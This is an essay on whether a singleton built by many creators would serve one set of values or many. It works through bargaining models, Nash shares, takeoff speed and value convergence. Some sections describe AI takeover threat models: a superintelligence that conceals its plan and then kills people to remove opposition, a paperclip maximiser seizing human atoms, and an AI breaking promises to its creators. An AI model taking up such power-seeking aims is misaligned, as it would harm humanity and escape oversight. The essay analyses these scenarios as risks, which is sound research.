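# Would a singleton carry out only one set of human values? The argument that many creators would force concessions

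## What a singleton is and what the argument claims

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the word by 1998, and writers on the long-term future adopted it, especially those who expect machines far more intelligent than people. Some people expect a singleton to impose one set of values on everything within its reach, perhaps for ever. Others reply that building one would take the work or consent of many people who want different things, and that each of them could demand concessions in return for helping, so the singleton would serve many sets of values.

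### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. By his definition, a singleton's top agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations meets neither condition, since its larger members can defy it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify either if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Two singletons could exist at once only if they were too far apart to affect each other.

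Very different arrangements fit this definition. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would be one if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. His oddest example, a shared moral code, has no ruler. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor one another well enough, staying outside becomes a disadvantage, and the rest join out of self-interest. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to make world society as a whole act towards common goals.

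He adds that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. The inhabitants or their representatives could decide what the whole should aim at. Even a machine at the top might only guarantee security and do a few other minimal jobs, and people might hardly notice it from day to day. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, which Pablo created, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. The definition doesn't guarantee variety, though. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues note in *Singleton* that any diversity would exist within strict limits, and that a singleton might destroy civilisation when it came to power.

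The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question and thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to the long growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also pointed to technologies, such as reliable lie detection, that could help one agency keep control, though he allowed that cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form. The historical trend is weak evidence, because it is equally compatible with the largest political units ceasing to grow once there are three or four great powers.

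Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that minds and polities never fully unify. Their parts act together while pursuing some narrow action against outside resistance, but the unity decays soon afterwards. This objection has some force against a singleton with a single will, but less against Bostrom's broader notion. The factions of a world republic could quarrel indefinitely and the republic would still be a singleton, provided no faction could break away or overthrow it. It is fair to doubt that any agency could meet that condition forever. The argument about concessions doesn't depend on settling that doubt, because it concerns only whose values a singleton would serve if people did build one.

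### One agency, how many values?

The number of agencies at the top of the world is separate from the number of values they serve. Bostrom (1998) drew this distinction in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to an online discussion, where he wrote that a singleton need not be a single mind and could contain many independent minds. He tied the concept to global efficiency but left open what the world would be efficient at. One possible goal he suggested was to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion. A singleton with that goal would serve about as many sets of values as it had inhabitants.

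Bostrom uses the word "agency" broadly, so if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count them together as a singleton even without a central authority. But a singleton can also exist without such agreement.

Yet his writing from the same period contains an early version of the view that a single value would win. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) reasoned that technology increasingly lets a civilisation make the world match its desires. It also lets people reshape those desires to fit their higher-order desires, meaning desires about what to desire. If the most influential agents hold only a few desires at the highest level, the civilisation has only a few possible outcomes. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis and offered it as a sketch of how one might reason about such things.

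Bostrom restated it in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to the novelist Vernor Vinge's forecast of runaway machine intelligence. Unless somebody makes a serious mistake, he wrote, a superintelligence will have the values of its creators. Matter throughout the colonised region of space would then settle into structures containing "as much of the chosen value as possible". Bostrom does not explain how the creators would choose a single value if there were several of them with different values, and the argument for concessions starts from that gap.

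The phrase "only one value" has a strong sense and some much weaker ones. Taken literally, it means one ultimate good. Bostrom's list of candidates begins with maximal total pleasure, and his remark about golf shows how severe that would be. People who value golf presumably do so because it is fun, so if direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres gave them far more fun with no ill effects, he sees no reason to suppose they would insist on the golf. A world arranged for total pleasure would keep golf, friendship and music only where nothing else produced pleasure more efficiently.

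Someone else may mean the values of one person or faction, which can themselves be varied. A dictator might care about his grandchildren, his country's glory, old buildings and his place in history. A singleton under his command could look varied from the inside and still serve other people's wishes only by accident. Bostrom gives a deliberately ludicrous example with two possible religions, A and B. Whichever one arises uses new technology to keep its followers and win converts, each success makes the next easier, and its adherents end up rebuilding as much of the cosmos as they can into whatever they hold sacred.

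A decision theorist may mean only that the agency has one utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts to make as high as possible in expectation. One such function can contain many people's aims. If U₁, U₂, … Uₙ are the utility functions of n people, the agency could maximise

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where each weight w fixes how much that person's ranking counts. Bostrom's list has an entry in this spirit, the average of present human "meta-desires", which he labels humanism. Nobody has found an uncontroversial way to choose the weights. *Gains from trade* recounts a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, to find a single method for resolving negotiations or merging rival moral theories. Maximising a weighted sum seemed evidently right, but every way of setting the weights had problems.

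People who argue for concessions deny that the singleton would serve a single ultimate good or a single faction. They can accept that it would have a single utility function. The objection that a coherent agency must have one therefore misses their argument, which is about what that function contains and who chose its contents.

### Some terms from bargaining

A party's *fallback* is what it expects to get if bargaining fails. Economists also call it the disagreement point. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver, both expect the court to award £10,000, and a trial would cost each £3,000. The cyclist's fallback is a gain of £7,000 and the driver's is a loss of £13,000, so both would be better off with any settlement between £7,000 and £13,000 than with a trial. The £6,000 gap equals their combined savings in legal costs, before subtracting any cost of settling.

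*Leverage* is what a party can withhold, destroy or win by force if there is no agreement. An hour before a wedding, the band's singer has a lot of leverage if nobody else in the band can sing, but very little if the drummer can. Her leverage depends on the others' fallback, because they will pay her up to the amount they would lose without her.

A promise is *credible* if the other side has reason to expect it to be kept even after their leverage is gone. A homeowner who pays for a new roof in advance has only the builder's word that he will do the work. If she holds back a third of the money until the roof is on, the builder has a reason of his own to finish.

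Values can also differ in how much extra resources are worth. With *linear values*, twice the resources are always worth twice as much. With *diminishing values*, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A hungry man has diminishing values about pizza because the first slice matters a lot to him and the eighth hardly at all. A charity that gives one slice each to eight hungry people values the eighth slice as much as the first.

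If each of them is offered a choice between half the pizza for certain and a coin toss for all of it, the hungry man takes the half. The charity, if it cares only about the expected number of people fed, is indifferent, and it would gamble if the chance of winning were 51 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to a contest over the future. Suppose a party with linear values has probability p of winning a fight that would destroy a fraction c of the prize. Its fallback is the share it expects from fighting, p(1 − c), and it will refuse anything smaller. If two parties are evenly matched and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, each has a fallback of 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for them to divide by agreeing. If the fight destroyed nothing, their fallbacks would add up to the whole prize, and parties with linear values would gain nothing by compromising. Parties with diminishing values would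 still gain, because each would give up some chance of getting everything to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with differing values who compete for power may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for total control.

### The argument

No early text seems to state the whole argument. The numbered form below is a reconstruction from mailing-list messages, essays and papers written for other purposes. "Creators" means everyone whose work, resources or consent the project needs. A "concession" is a share of the outcome given to another party's values in return for that party's cooperation.

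1. Bringing a singleton into being takes many creators.
2. The creators' values differ.
3. Each creator has leverage.
4. The creators can agree on terms that will still bind once the singleton exists.
5. One agency can serve their different values together at a tolerable cost to each.

Therefore the singleton will serve more than one set of values.

The "will" should be "will probably", because parties who would both gain from a settlement sometimes fail to reach one. In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) analysed two agents who are uncertain about each other's fighting potential. They found that if conflict would destroy little enough, any contract between the two must leave some chance of conflict. This is less of a concern when a struggle might destroy much of what the parties are fighting over.

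The dispute over who has leverage concerns premises 1 and 3. People may do necessary work and still get no say over the terms. In *SIAI critique*, a reply to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard predicted that the corporations and governments that build the largest AIs will define those machines' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He expected the breakthrough ideas to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to serve broad human interests, but he also expected wealthy organisations to learn those ideas. If he is right, premise 1 is true but premise 3 is false of most of the people who did the work, because inventors cannot withhold an idea that has already spread. Hibbard looked instead to a strong public movement that would drive government regulation,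 which is a different kind of leverage held by different people. Premise 1 might also be false if one party had a large enough technological lead, since it might not need anyone else's consent.

Designers might also try to make bargaining unnecessary. SIAI proposed a machine that would act on humanity's "collective volition", roughly what people together would want if they understood more. One stated aim was to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the machine's starting design. Hibbard objected in *SIAI CV critique* that this discounts the politics that come before the machine exists. The objection has some merit, because a fair design removes that motive only for people who accept that it is fair and trust its builders.

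Premise 2 looks the safest of the five, given how much people disagree now. It could still fail if their values converged before the terms were set. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, suggests that people can reach a very narrow target if they aim at it. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet people have built many aircraft. If people's values converged on a single target in this way, a singleton would serve one set of values and no creator would have reason to object.

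The dispute over premise 4 is whether the promises would be kept. Yudkowsky (1999) gave an early and clear statement of the problem in *Singularity Mind-Benders*, which imagines a superintelligence with a reason to use human beings for their spare atoms. Humans who foresee this will refuse to create it. It would clearly gain by setting aside a quadrillionth of its computing power for them in return for being created, but they cannot bargain with it until after they have created it, and by then "our hold is gone". The deal fails even though the superintelligence would give up almost nothing, so the small size of the concessions under premise 5 does not support premise 4. Human creators face a version of the same problem whenever only some of them will command the finished singleton.

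The dispute over how much the concessions would be worth concerns premise 5. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* includes a toy model in which "bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing societies. Their "rivals" have preferences that are linear in resources and incompatible with that goal, such as wanting space left pristine. Every galaxy one side gains is then one the other loses, so no arrangement lets one side satisfy the other while losing little itself. If the rivals instead valued each additional galaxy less than the last, a modest reserve of untouched space might satisfy them.

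Even if all five premises hold, the argument shows only that a singleton would carry out more than one set of human values. That would be true if two generals divided the world between their creeds, and everyone else could get nothing. The bargain covers the values of creators who have leverage. Children, animals and people not yet born have no leverage, so they depend on some creator caring enough about them to use part of a concession on their behalf.

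## The case that one set of values would prevail

Someone who expects a singleton to serve one set of values can argue that other people will have no leverage over its creators, that the creators' terms will not bind, or that their values will no longer differ. The terms might not bind because the creators fight for control of the finished agency, or because they build a machine with goals that none of them chose. These arguments are independent, so a critic needs only one to succeed.

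### A lead too large to bargain with

Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument about leverage in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines far more intelligent than people. The argument centers on a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one party to take control of the world against all opposition. A party with such a lead expects to get almost everything even if bargaining fails. Nobody else can withhold, destroy or seize enough to make it compromise, so premise 3, that each creator has leverage, is false. If the party gained its lead without needing anyone else's work or consent, premise 1 is false too.

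The argument starts from how quickly a machine might improve. Bostrom writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work on itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Recalcitrance might fall as well. If one missing idea had been holding machines below the human level, finding it could carry a system well past that level at once. Bostrom concludes that the climb from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence, which he calls the takeoff, will probably take anything from minutes to a few years. He thinks decades less likely.

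He then compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between rivals. In six technology races between the twentieth-century superpowers, the nearest follower trailed the leader by between about one month, for human spaceflight, and about sixty months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days, even a one-month lead lets the leader finish before anyone else has begun, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

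A takeoff of intermediate length may or may not give the leading project a decisive advantage. Bostrom gives an example in which a moderate lead is enough. The takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and the leader starts six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival is halfway through its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The leader can use those three months to disable the rival.

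A power with such a lead might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom lists several things that hold human powers back: states get diminishing returns from more territory, leaders cannot foresee what a seizure of power will bring, conspirators fear one another, and conquest is ruinously expensive. A machine might have none of the first three problems, and a sufficient technological lead would reduce the fourth. He imagines, for example, a country that could disarm every other at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

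Even so, the argument shows only that nobody could force the leader to make concessions. The leader might make them anyway, out of generosity or principle, and Bostrom allows that it might use its lead to set up a fair and representative world government. To conclude that one set of values would prevail, a critic must also assume that the leader would not want to share.

Bostrom's claim about speed has drawn the most criticism. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, restates the argument for a quick takeoff more formally but expresses doubt that it holds. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, observed that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

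In the same discussion, a participant called diegocaleiro doubted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He argued that it could win by controlling a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or by stealing what others produced. Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought somebody was much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize everyone else's. But a project that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth as much growth to reach the same size. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change would bring a decisive advantage,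 especially if it took the world by surprise.

One party might still win even if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defended that view by analogy with historical cases, and presented it as one argument among many. The followers might not unite against the leader. The second- to tenth-strongest countries in the world could usually overwhelm the strongest if they joined forces, but they seldom do.

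The best reply is that a leading project depends on its contributors until its lead becomes decisive. It needs staff, money, equipment and a government that lets it continue. Rivals who anticipate a decisive lead can sabotage the project. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US military controlled it and answered to a government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults.

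A leader who expects to be very strong may also find it easier to offer benefits in exchange for support than to compel it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who pairs "robust military superiority" with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support a democratic coalition's strategy.

People who help create a singleton may still fail to win concessions. JoshuaFox, another member of the reading group, cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men defeated millions. A second commenter objected that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards, mistakenly believing they would keep a favoured position afterwards. The Spaniards needed these allies, but the allies lost their leverage once the war was over. Contributors to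 a singleton would have to secure concessions while the leader still needed them, and how long that lasts depends on the size of the leads and on who can be replaced.

### A struggle for control of the finished agency

Even if the founders have leverage and agree to share control, there is reason to doubt premise 4, that their terms will still bind once the singleton exists. A singleton has no equal or superior that could enforce the terms against whoever runs it, and full control is worth more than any share the terms could grant.

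When Yudkowsky defended singletons in an online debate in 2008, one reader worried that a tyrant would eventually win control. If one person ruled, Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts would apply, and if a group ruled, the struggle to control it would come before everything else. The reader took little comfort from democratic control, since voters can also rush into disaster, and saw no reason to expect the people who wrote the first constitution to turn down the chance to be king. A tyrant with complete control over physical space and advanced technology would leave little hope that freedom could revive.

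The force of this comes from the difference between a tyranny that ends and one that lasts for ever. Suppose there is a fixed chance h each year that somebody seizes control, and that nobody can ever undo it. The chance that shared rule survives t years is then

(1 − h)ᵗ

If h, the chance that shared rule ends in a given year, is one in a thousand, shared rule has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand. An arrangement that looks safe within any one lifetime would therefore almost certainly fail over the time a singleton might last.

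The winning group could also shrink. Bostrom imagines a hundred people in a position to take over the world. Sixty of them could exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the other twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. If bare majorities kept doing this, twenty would become eleven, then six, four, three and two. Bostrom himself used the example to explain why human groups hesitate to seize power at all. Each of the hundred can see that he might be in the next minority, and so has a reason to uphold the rules that protect minorities.

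The best reply to the worry is that founders who can foresee the struggle have good reason to design against it, especially those who expect to lose. They could divide the powers needed for a coup, insist on a large majority for any change to the terms, or hand enforcement to a machine. Yudkowsky told the reader that Acton's dictum describes how power corrupts human beings, and that a well-made machine need not share that tendency. One kind of singleton he suggested was something like an operating system for the galaxy, with an 80 per cent vote required for the highest level of access.

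The danger to shared rule could also fall over time. If it began at one in a thousand a year and halved every century, shared rule would have about a four in five chance of lasting forever. Surveillance could make a shared constitution permanent, just as it could a tyranny.

These answers depend on the founders getting the design right before anyone has won, and Yudkowsky conceded that trusting the people who set up the machine is not simple. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a scenario in which a government partly nationalises AI and a small oversight committee ends up in charge, with the head of the AI company as only one of several members. The group regards such an extreme concentration of power as undesirable. Its members also guess that, if people keep control of AI, there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that the head of an AI company will use it to become dictator.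 That wide range is a small team's judgement, but people who take the danger seriously don't seem to regard a single human victor as inevitable.

### Goals that no creator chose

The founders could keep every promise to one another and still see none of their values carried out. If the singleton is a machine, they have to give it the goals they agreed on, and they may not know how. In the message quoted earlier, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. On this argument, such a mistake is likely, or at least hard to avoid.

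*Superintelligence* explains why it would have such serious consequences. A project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but the machine would hold that power more directly and might be able to assert itself against its makers as well as everyone else. *Superintelligence 8*, a post on a later chapter, summarises the last stage of the takeover Bostrom imagines, in which the machine stops hiding its plan and carries it out, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

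In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky considered a machine that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating people, it would take all the resources it could get, including the atoms in human bodies, unless a treaty already bound it, because taking them would give it a payoff of 1,000 instead of 10. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* estimates that the matter and energy within reach could support 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. A quadrillionth of those resources, the share in Yudkowsky's earlier example, would still support 10⁴³ lives, but the machine would have no reason to spare it.

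This failure of premise 4 differs from a coup, in which someone breaks the agreement and gains by it. Here the creators may all try to honour their agreement, but it is never built into the machine that was supposed to carry it out. The singleton serves whatever goals the machine happens to have, which need not match those of any person or faction.

For that reason the argument does not support the view that one human faction would win. It implies that every plan for the singleton's values would fail, including a dictator's. A general who seized the project and ordered the machine to glorify his country would fail in the same way as a committee that asked it to serve everybody. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate risks. A singleton with goals that nobody chose would not carry out any set of human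 values.

The danger may be greater for a shared plan, because a mixture of many people's values is harder to specify than one person's, and a hurried committee might simplify its terms to get a machine that works. But one person's wishes are already complicated and often inconsistent, so builders who could make a machine follow them reliably would have solved much of the problem of a shared plan.

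### Values that converge

Everyone might come to want the same things. Premise 2 would then be false, and one set of values would prevail without anybody imposing it. Bostrom described a singleton that would form this way, through what he calls convergent evolution. It would have no central authority and would consist of advanced cultures with the same basic values.

There is some reason to expect one set of values to prevail. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they predict different consequences. Advisers far more intelligent than people could correct factual errors and point out bad reasoning. Selection might also favour one set of values. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so over a long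 period they could come to own most wealth.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examined these arguments in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* and found them weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who disagree about purposes can all want more of them. Once everyone has plenty, they will turn to those purposes and will no longer agree on what to pursue. Someone who values pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which a person has hardly any preferences left. Someone who values the satisfaction of preferences might think that life gets worse as it becomes more blissful.

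Present agreement may also reflect how little people have thought about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres will still be close, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Technology would let people take their reflection further, since they could alter their own minds and consult advisers with different training and personalities. Patient savers needn't agree either, since they could be saving for their own pleasure, for a religion or for more shrines to themselves.

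Their main argument concerns what they call *free parameters*, choices that an ethical theory leaves open. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. They must still decide what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best among an enormous number that nobody has yet had. If there are no moral facts apart from people's attitudes, they need not make the same choices. People who value other things besides happiness have more to decide, including how to trade one good against another and how quickly the value of each diminishes.

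People also differ in how they reflect. They differ in how readily they give up strong intuitions for a simpler theory, how much they want their preferences to be consistent, and how far they are willing to move from what they want now. Each could reason without any mistake of fact or logic and still reach different conclusions. They could avoid this by finding the correct way to reflect, but only if there is one, and those who deny that there are moral facts have little reason to believe there is.

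Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if there are moral facts, but still far from assured. The moral truth might seem alien to most people. They might believe it without acting on it, much as people accept that they should give to charity but don't, or they might avoid learning it.

This case is strong against exact convergence, which it was meant to address. The original question was whether people would converge on the *correct* values closely enough to reach a future nearly as good as possible. A singleton would serve one set of values even if everybody had converged on mistaken ones, so the difficulty of finding the truth matters less here. Loose agreement might also be enough to make a singleton's policies look uniform to an outsider, though its creators would still have some differences to bargain over.

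Convergence also faces a timing problem. The advisers who might bring people together would arrive at about the same time as a machine capable of becoming the singleton, so unless the creators postponed their decision, they would set its goals with the values they already had. Older kinds of pressure can work sooner, but they are less benign. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If the creators' values converged in that way, the stronger party's power would be much of the reason.

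If the creators' values converge freely, they don't need concessions from one another. Each could still demand terms, but the others would already intend to meet them. Convergence therefore doesn't help someone who hopes to impose his own values on people who reject them. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, in which some people converge on good values and then trade with those who have not.

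## The case that many creators would have to make concessions

People whose values never converge may still prefer a deal to a fight, and Tomasik worked out in some detail what they would gain from a deal.

### Why rivals might prefer a deal

Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which will let the winner control the future. The ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. The welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side rates its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0. The two sides are equally likely to win, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

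But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species than the number of animals, and more about big, majestic creatures than about termites. The welfarists could then remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. They could also supply lifelike robots or simulations in which nothing suffers. If each side rates this arrangement at 60, both do better than they would by racing.

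Parties can also gain by swapping resources. Suppose one faction wants to fill space with happy minds and another with paperclips. The paperclip makers need planets rich in iron and carbon, while the other faction needs stars to power its computers. If both are indifferent to risk, each can treat a chance p of winning everything as owning a fraction p of everything, and they can trade planets for stars.

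The case is stronger for people who do mind risk. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps five or ten backups, would find a tiny guaranteed share nearly as good as the whole universe. A settlement works like insurance for her. Only one side needs to mind risk, just as an insurer can be indifferent to a risk that its customer would pay to avoid.

These concessions don't require goodwill. Tomasik has significant reservations about space colonisation, but he would let others pursue it if they kept safeguards against suffering in return. He measures each side's power by its chance of winning if the contest continued, taking its prospects for growth into account. Holding out for a better deal can be a mistake. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. But settling early can also be a mistake, and Tomasik thinks that the movement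 to reduce wild-animal suffering may grow a great deal and shouldn't settle for little now.

People and animals fight often, which is odd if deals are so attractive. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of a hundred cows and avoid injury. Charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate could each cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both like, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008. Tomasik suggests several reasons why they don't make such deals. Each side may overrate its chances, or may know that it is weaker and not want to admit it by accepting worse terms. Some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

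Other parties might understand the offer and still refuse it. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather toss a coin for everything. He thinks such agents are rare. Sacred values are more common, and people who hold them often become less willing to compromise when offered money. They are more willing to trade one sacred thing for another. Commitment is also a problem, because a deal is worth little if the winner can ignore it once it has no opposition left.

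Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) tries to estimate how much compromise could reduce suffering. In its example, two superpowers race to build AI. The future would contain an amount of suffering X if one won and 1.02X if the other did. If each is equally likely to win, the expected amount is 1.01X. The essay assumes that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, or by about one part in a thousand.

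The essay then multiplies this by a string of deliberately low guesses:

- a 40 per cent chance that humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI over the next few centuries
- a 20 per cent chance that it then builds strong AI
- a 5 per cent chance that the AI captures human values
- a 5 per cent chance that those values last
- a 10 per cent chance that nations compete to build it for their own ends
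- a 10 per cent chance that enough work could turn the competition into compromise, where "enough" means one working adult in a hundred for two centuries
- a 10 per cent chance that the difference between the two countries would be permanent
- a factor of 0.3, because efforts to promote cooperation might backfire

Divided by the ten billion years of work involved, this comes to 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering prevented by one person working for one year. The essay puts the expected suffering that people today could affect at 10²⁵ years, so each year of work would prevent 60,000 years of suffering.

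That total is very sensitive to its assumptions. It includes a discount of 10⁻¹⁰ for the implausibility of anyone now having so much influence, and a discount of 10⁻⁵ would make the total six billion years. The essay warns readers not to compare it with ordinary estimates of cost-effectiveness. The reduction of one part in a thousand is more instructive, though it is also a guess. Rivals who want nearly the same things have little to gain from a deal, because neither would lose much if the other won.

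### A worked example

Political scientists apply similar reasoning to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be a range of settlements that both prefer to war. His argument assumes that they agree on the odds of winning, can divide what they are disputing, and are not risk-seeking.

Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and fighting would destroy a tenth of all resources. The winner would take the remaining nine tenths and the loser would get nothing.

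If both value resources linearly, fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B. A will accept any share above 0.54, and B any share above 0.36. These minimums add up to 0.90, so A and B only have to divide the 0.10 that the fight would have destroyed.

Now suppose that each party's utility is the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the resources is half as good as all of them. Fighting gives A an expected utility of 0.6 × √0.9, or about 0.57. A would get the same utility from a guaranteed share of 0.57², or about 0.32. The same calculation for B gives a share of about 0.14. This leaves more than half of all resources to divide, even though A is as strong as before and the fight is as destructive.

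Both parties prefer every division inside the range to a fight, so the range alone doesn't determine who gets what. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed an answer that economists still use. If u is the utility a party gets from the deal and d is the utility of its fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

which is A's gain over its fallback multiplied by B's.

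Nash derived this product from a few conditions. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome. Parties in symmetrical positions should gain equally. The outcome also should not depend on the units used to measure utility. A product meets this last condition because doubling all of A's utilities doubles the product for every deal, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's tastes, which is a lot to assume about the founders of a singleton.

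In the linear case, if A's share is x, the product is (x − 0.54)(0.64 − x). It is highest halfway between the two limits, so A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.41. In the square-root case, A gets about 0.60 and B about 0.40. The shares are almost the same, but both parties have far more reason to settle in the square-root case. Compared with fighting, the deal raises A's utility by about 9 per cent in the linear case and about 36 per cent in the square-root case, and B's by about 14 and 67 per cent.

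Tomasik ran a similar calculation for the ecologists and the welfarists, with the ecologists holding 80 per cent of the power. He assumed that the ecologists' utility is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of the welfarists' utility. The Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Fighting would have given them 80 and 20, so the welfarists gain more from the deal but still end up with much less than the ecologists.

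In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of conditions from Nash's also leads to a single solution. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the worked example, it also gives A 0.59 in the linear case and about 0.60 in the square-root case, so the choice between the two rules doesn't affect the argument here.

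More seriously, these calculations don't establish that a singleton would serve several sets of values. A party with linear values likes a 59 per cent chance of getting everything as much as a guaranteed 59 per cent of it. So A and B could avoid the fight by drawing lots for the whole universe, and the singleton would then serve only the winner. Nash explicitly allowed for bargains in which chance decides who gains, and Fearon notes that mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

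The square-root parties would not do this, because a 60 per cent chance of everything gives A a utility of 0.60, while a certain share of 0.60 gives it 0.77. Linear parties would have a positive reason to divide the universe only if they valued different parts of it, like the stars and planets in Tomasik's example, or if a single use of resources satisfied both.

### How leverage limits concessions

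If A is certain to win and values are linear, A's fallback is 0.9 and B's is 0. B can get at most the tenth that a fight would destroy, because A would rather fight than give up more. The Nash solution gives B half of that tenth. With square-root utility, B gets even less, about 0.03, because a small share already gives B much of what it wants, so it has more to lose if the talks fail.

| A's chance of winning | Values | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left to divide | Nash shares (A, B) |
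|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Linear | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.59, 0.41 |
| 0.6 | Square root | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 1 | Linear | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| 1 | Square root | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.97, 0.03 |

The arithmetic is the same if B can withhold something instead of destroying it. If A could secure only 0.9 without B's help, and all of it with that help, B can again claim part of the remaining tenth. But if A could disarm everyone at the press of a button, as in Bostrom's example, and needed nothing from them, B would have no claim. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore an extreme case of the same model. People who expect a single victor and people who expect a bargain can both use this model and disagree only about its inputs.

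For linear values the shares follow a simple formula. If A wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction c, then

A's share = p(1 − c) + c/2

B's share = (1 − p)(1 − c) + c/2

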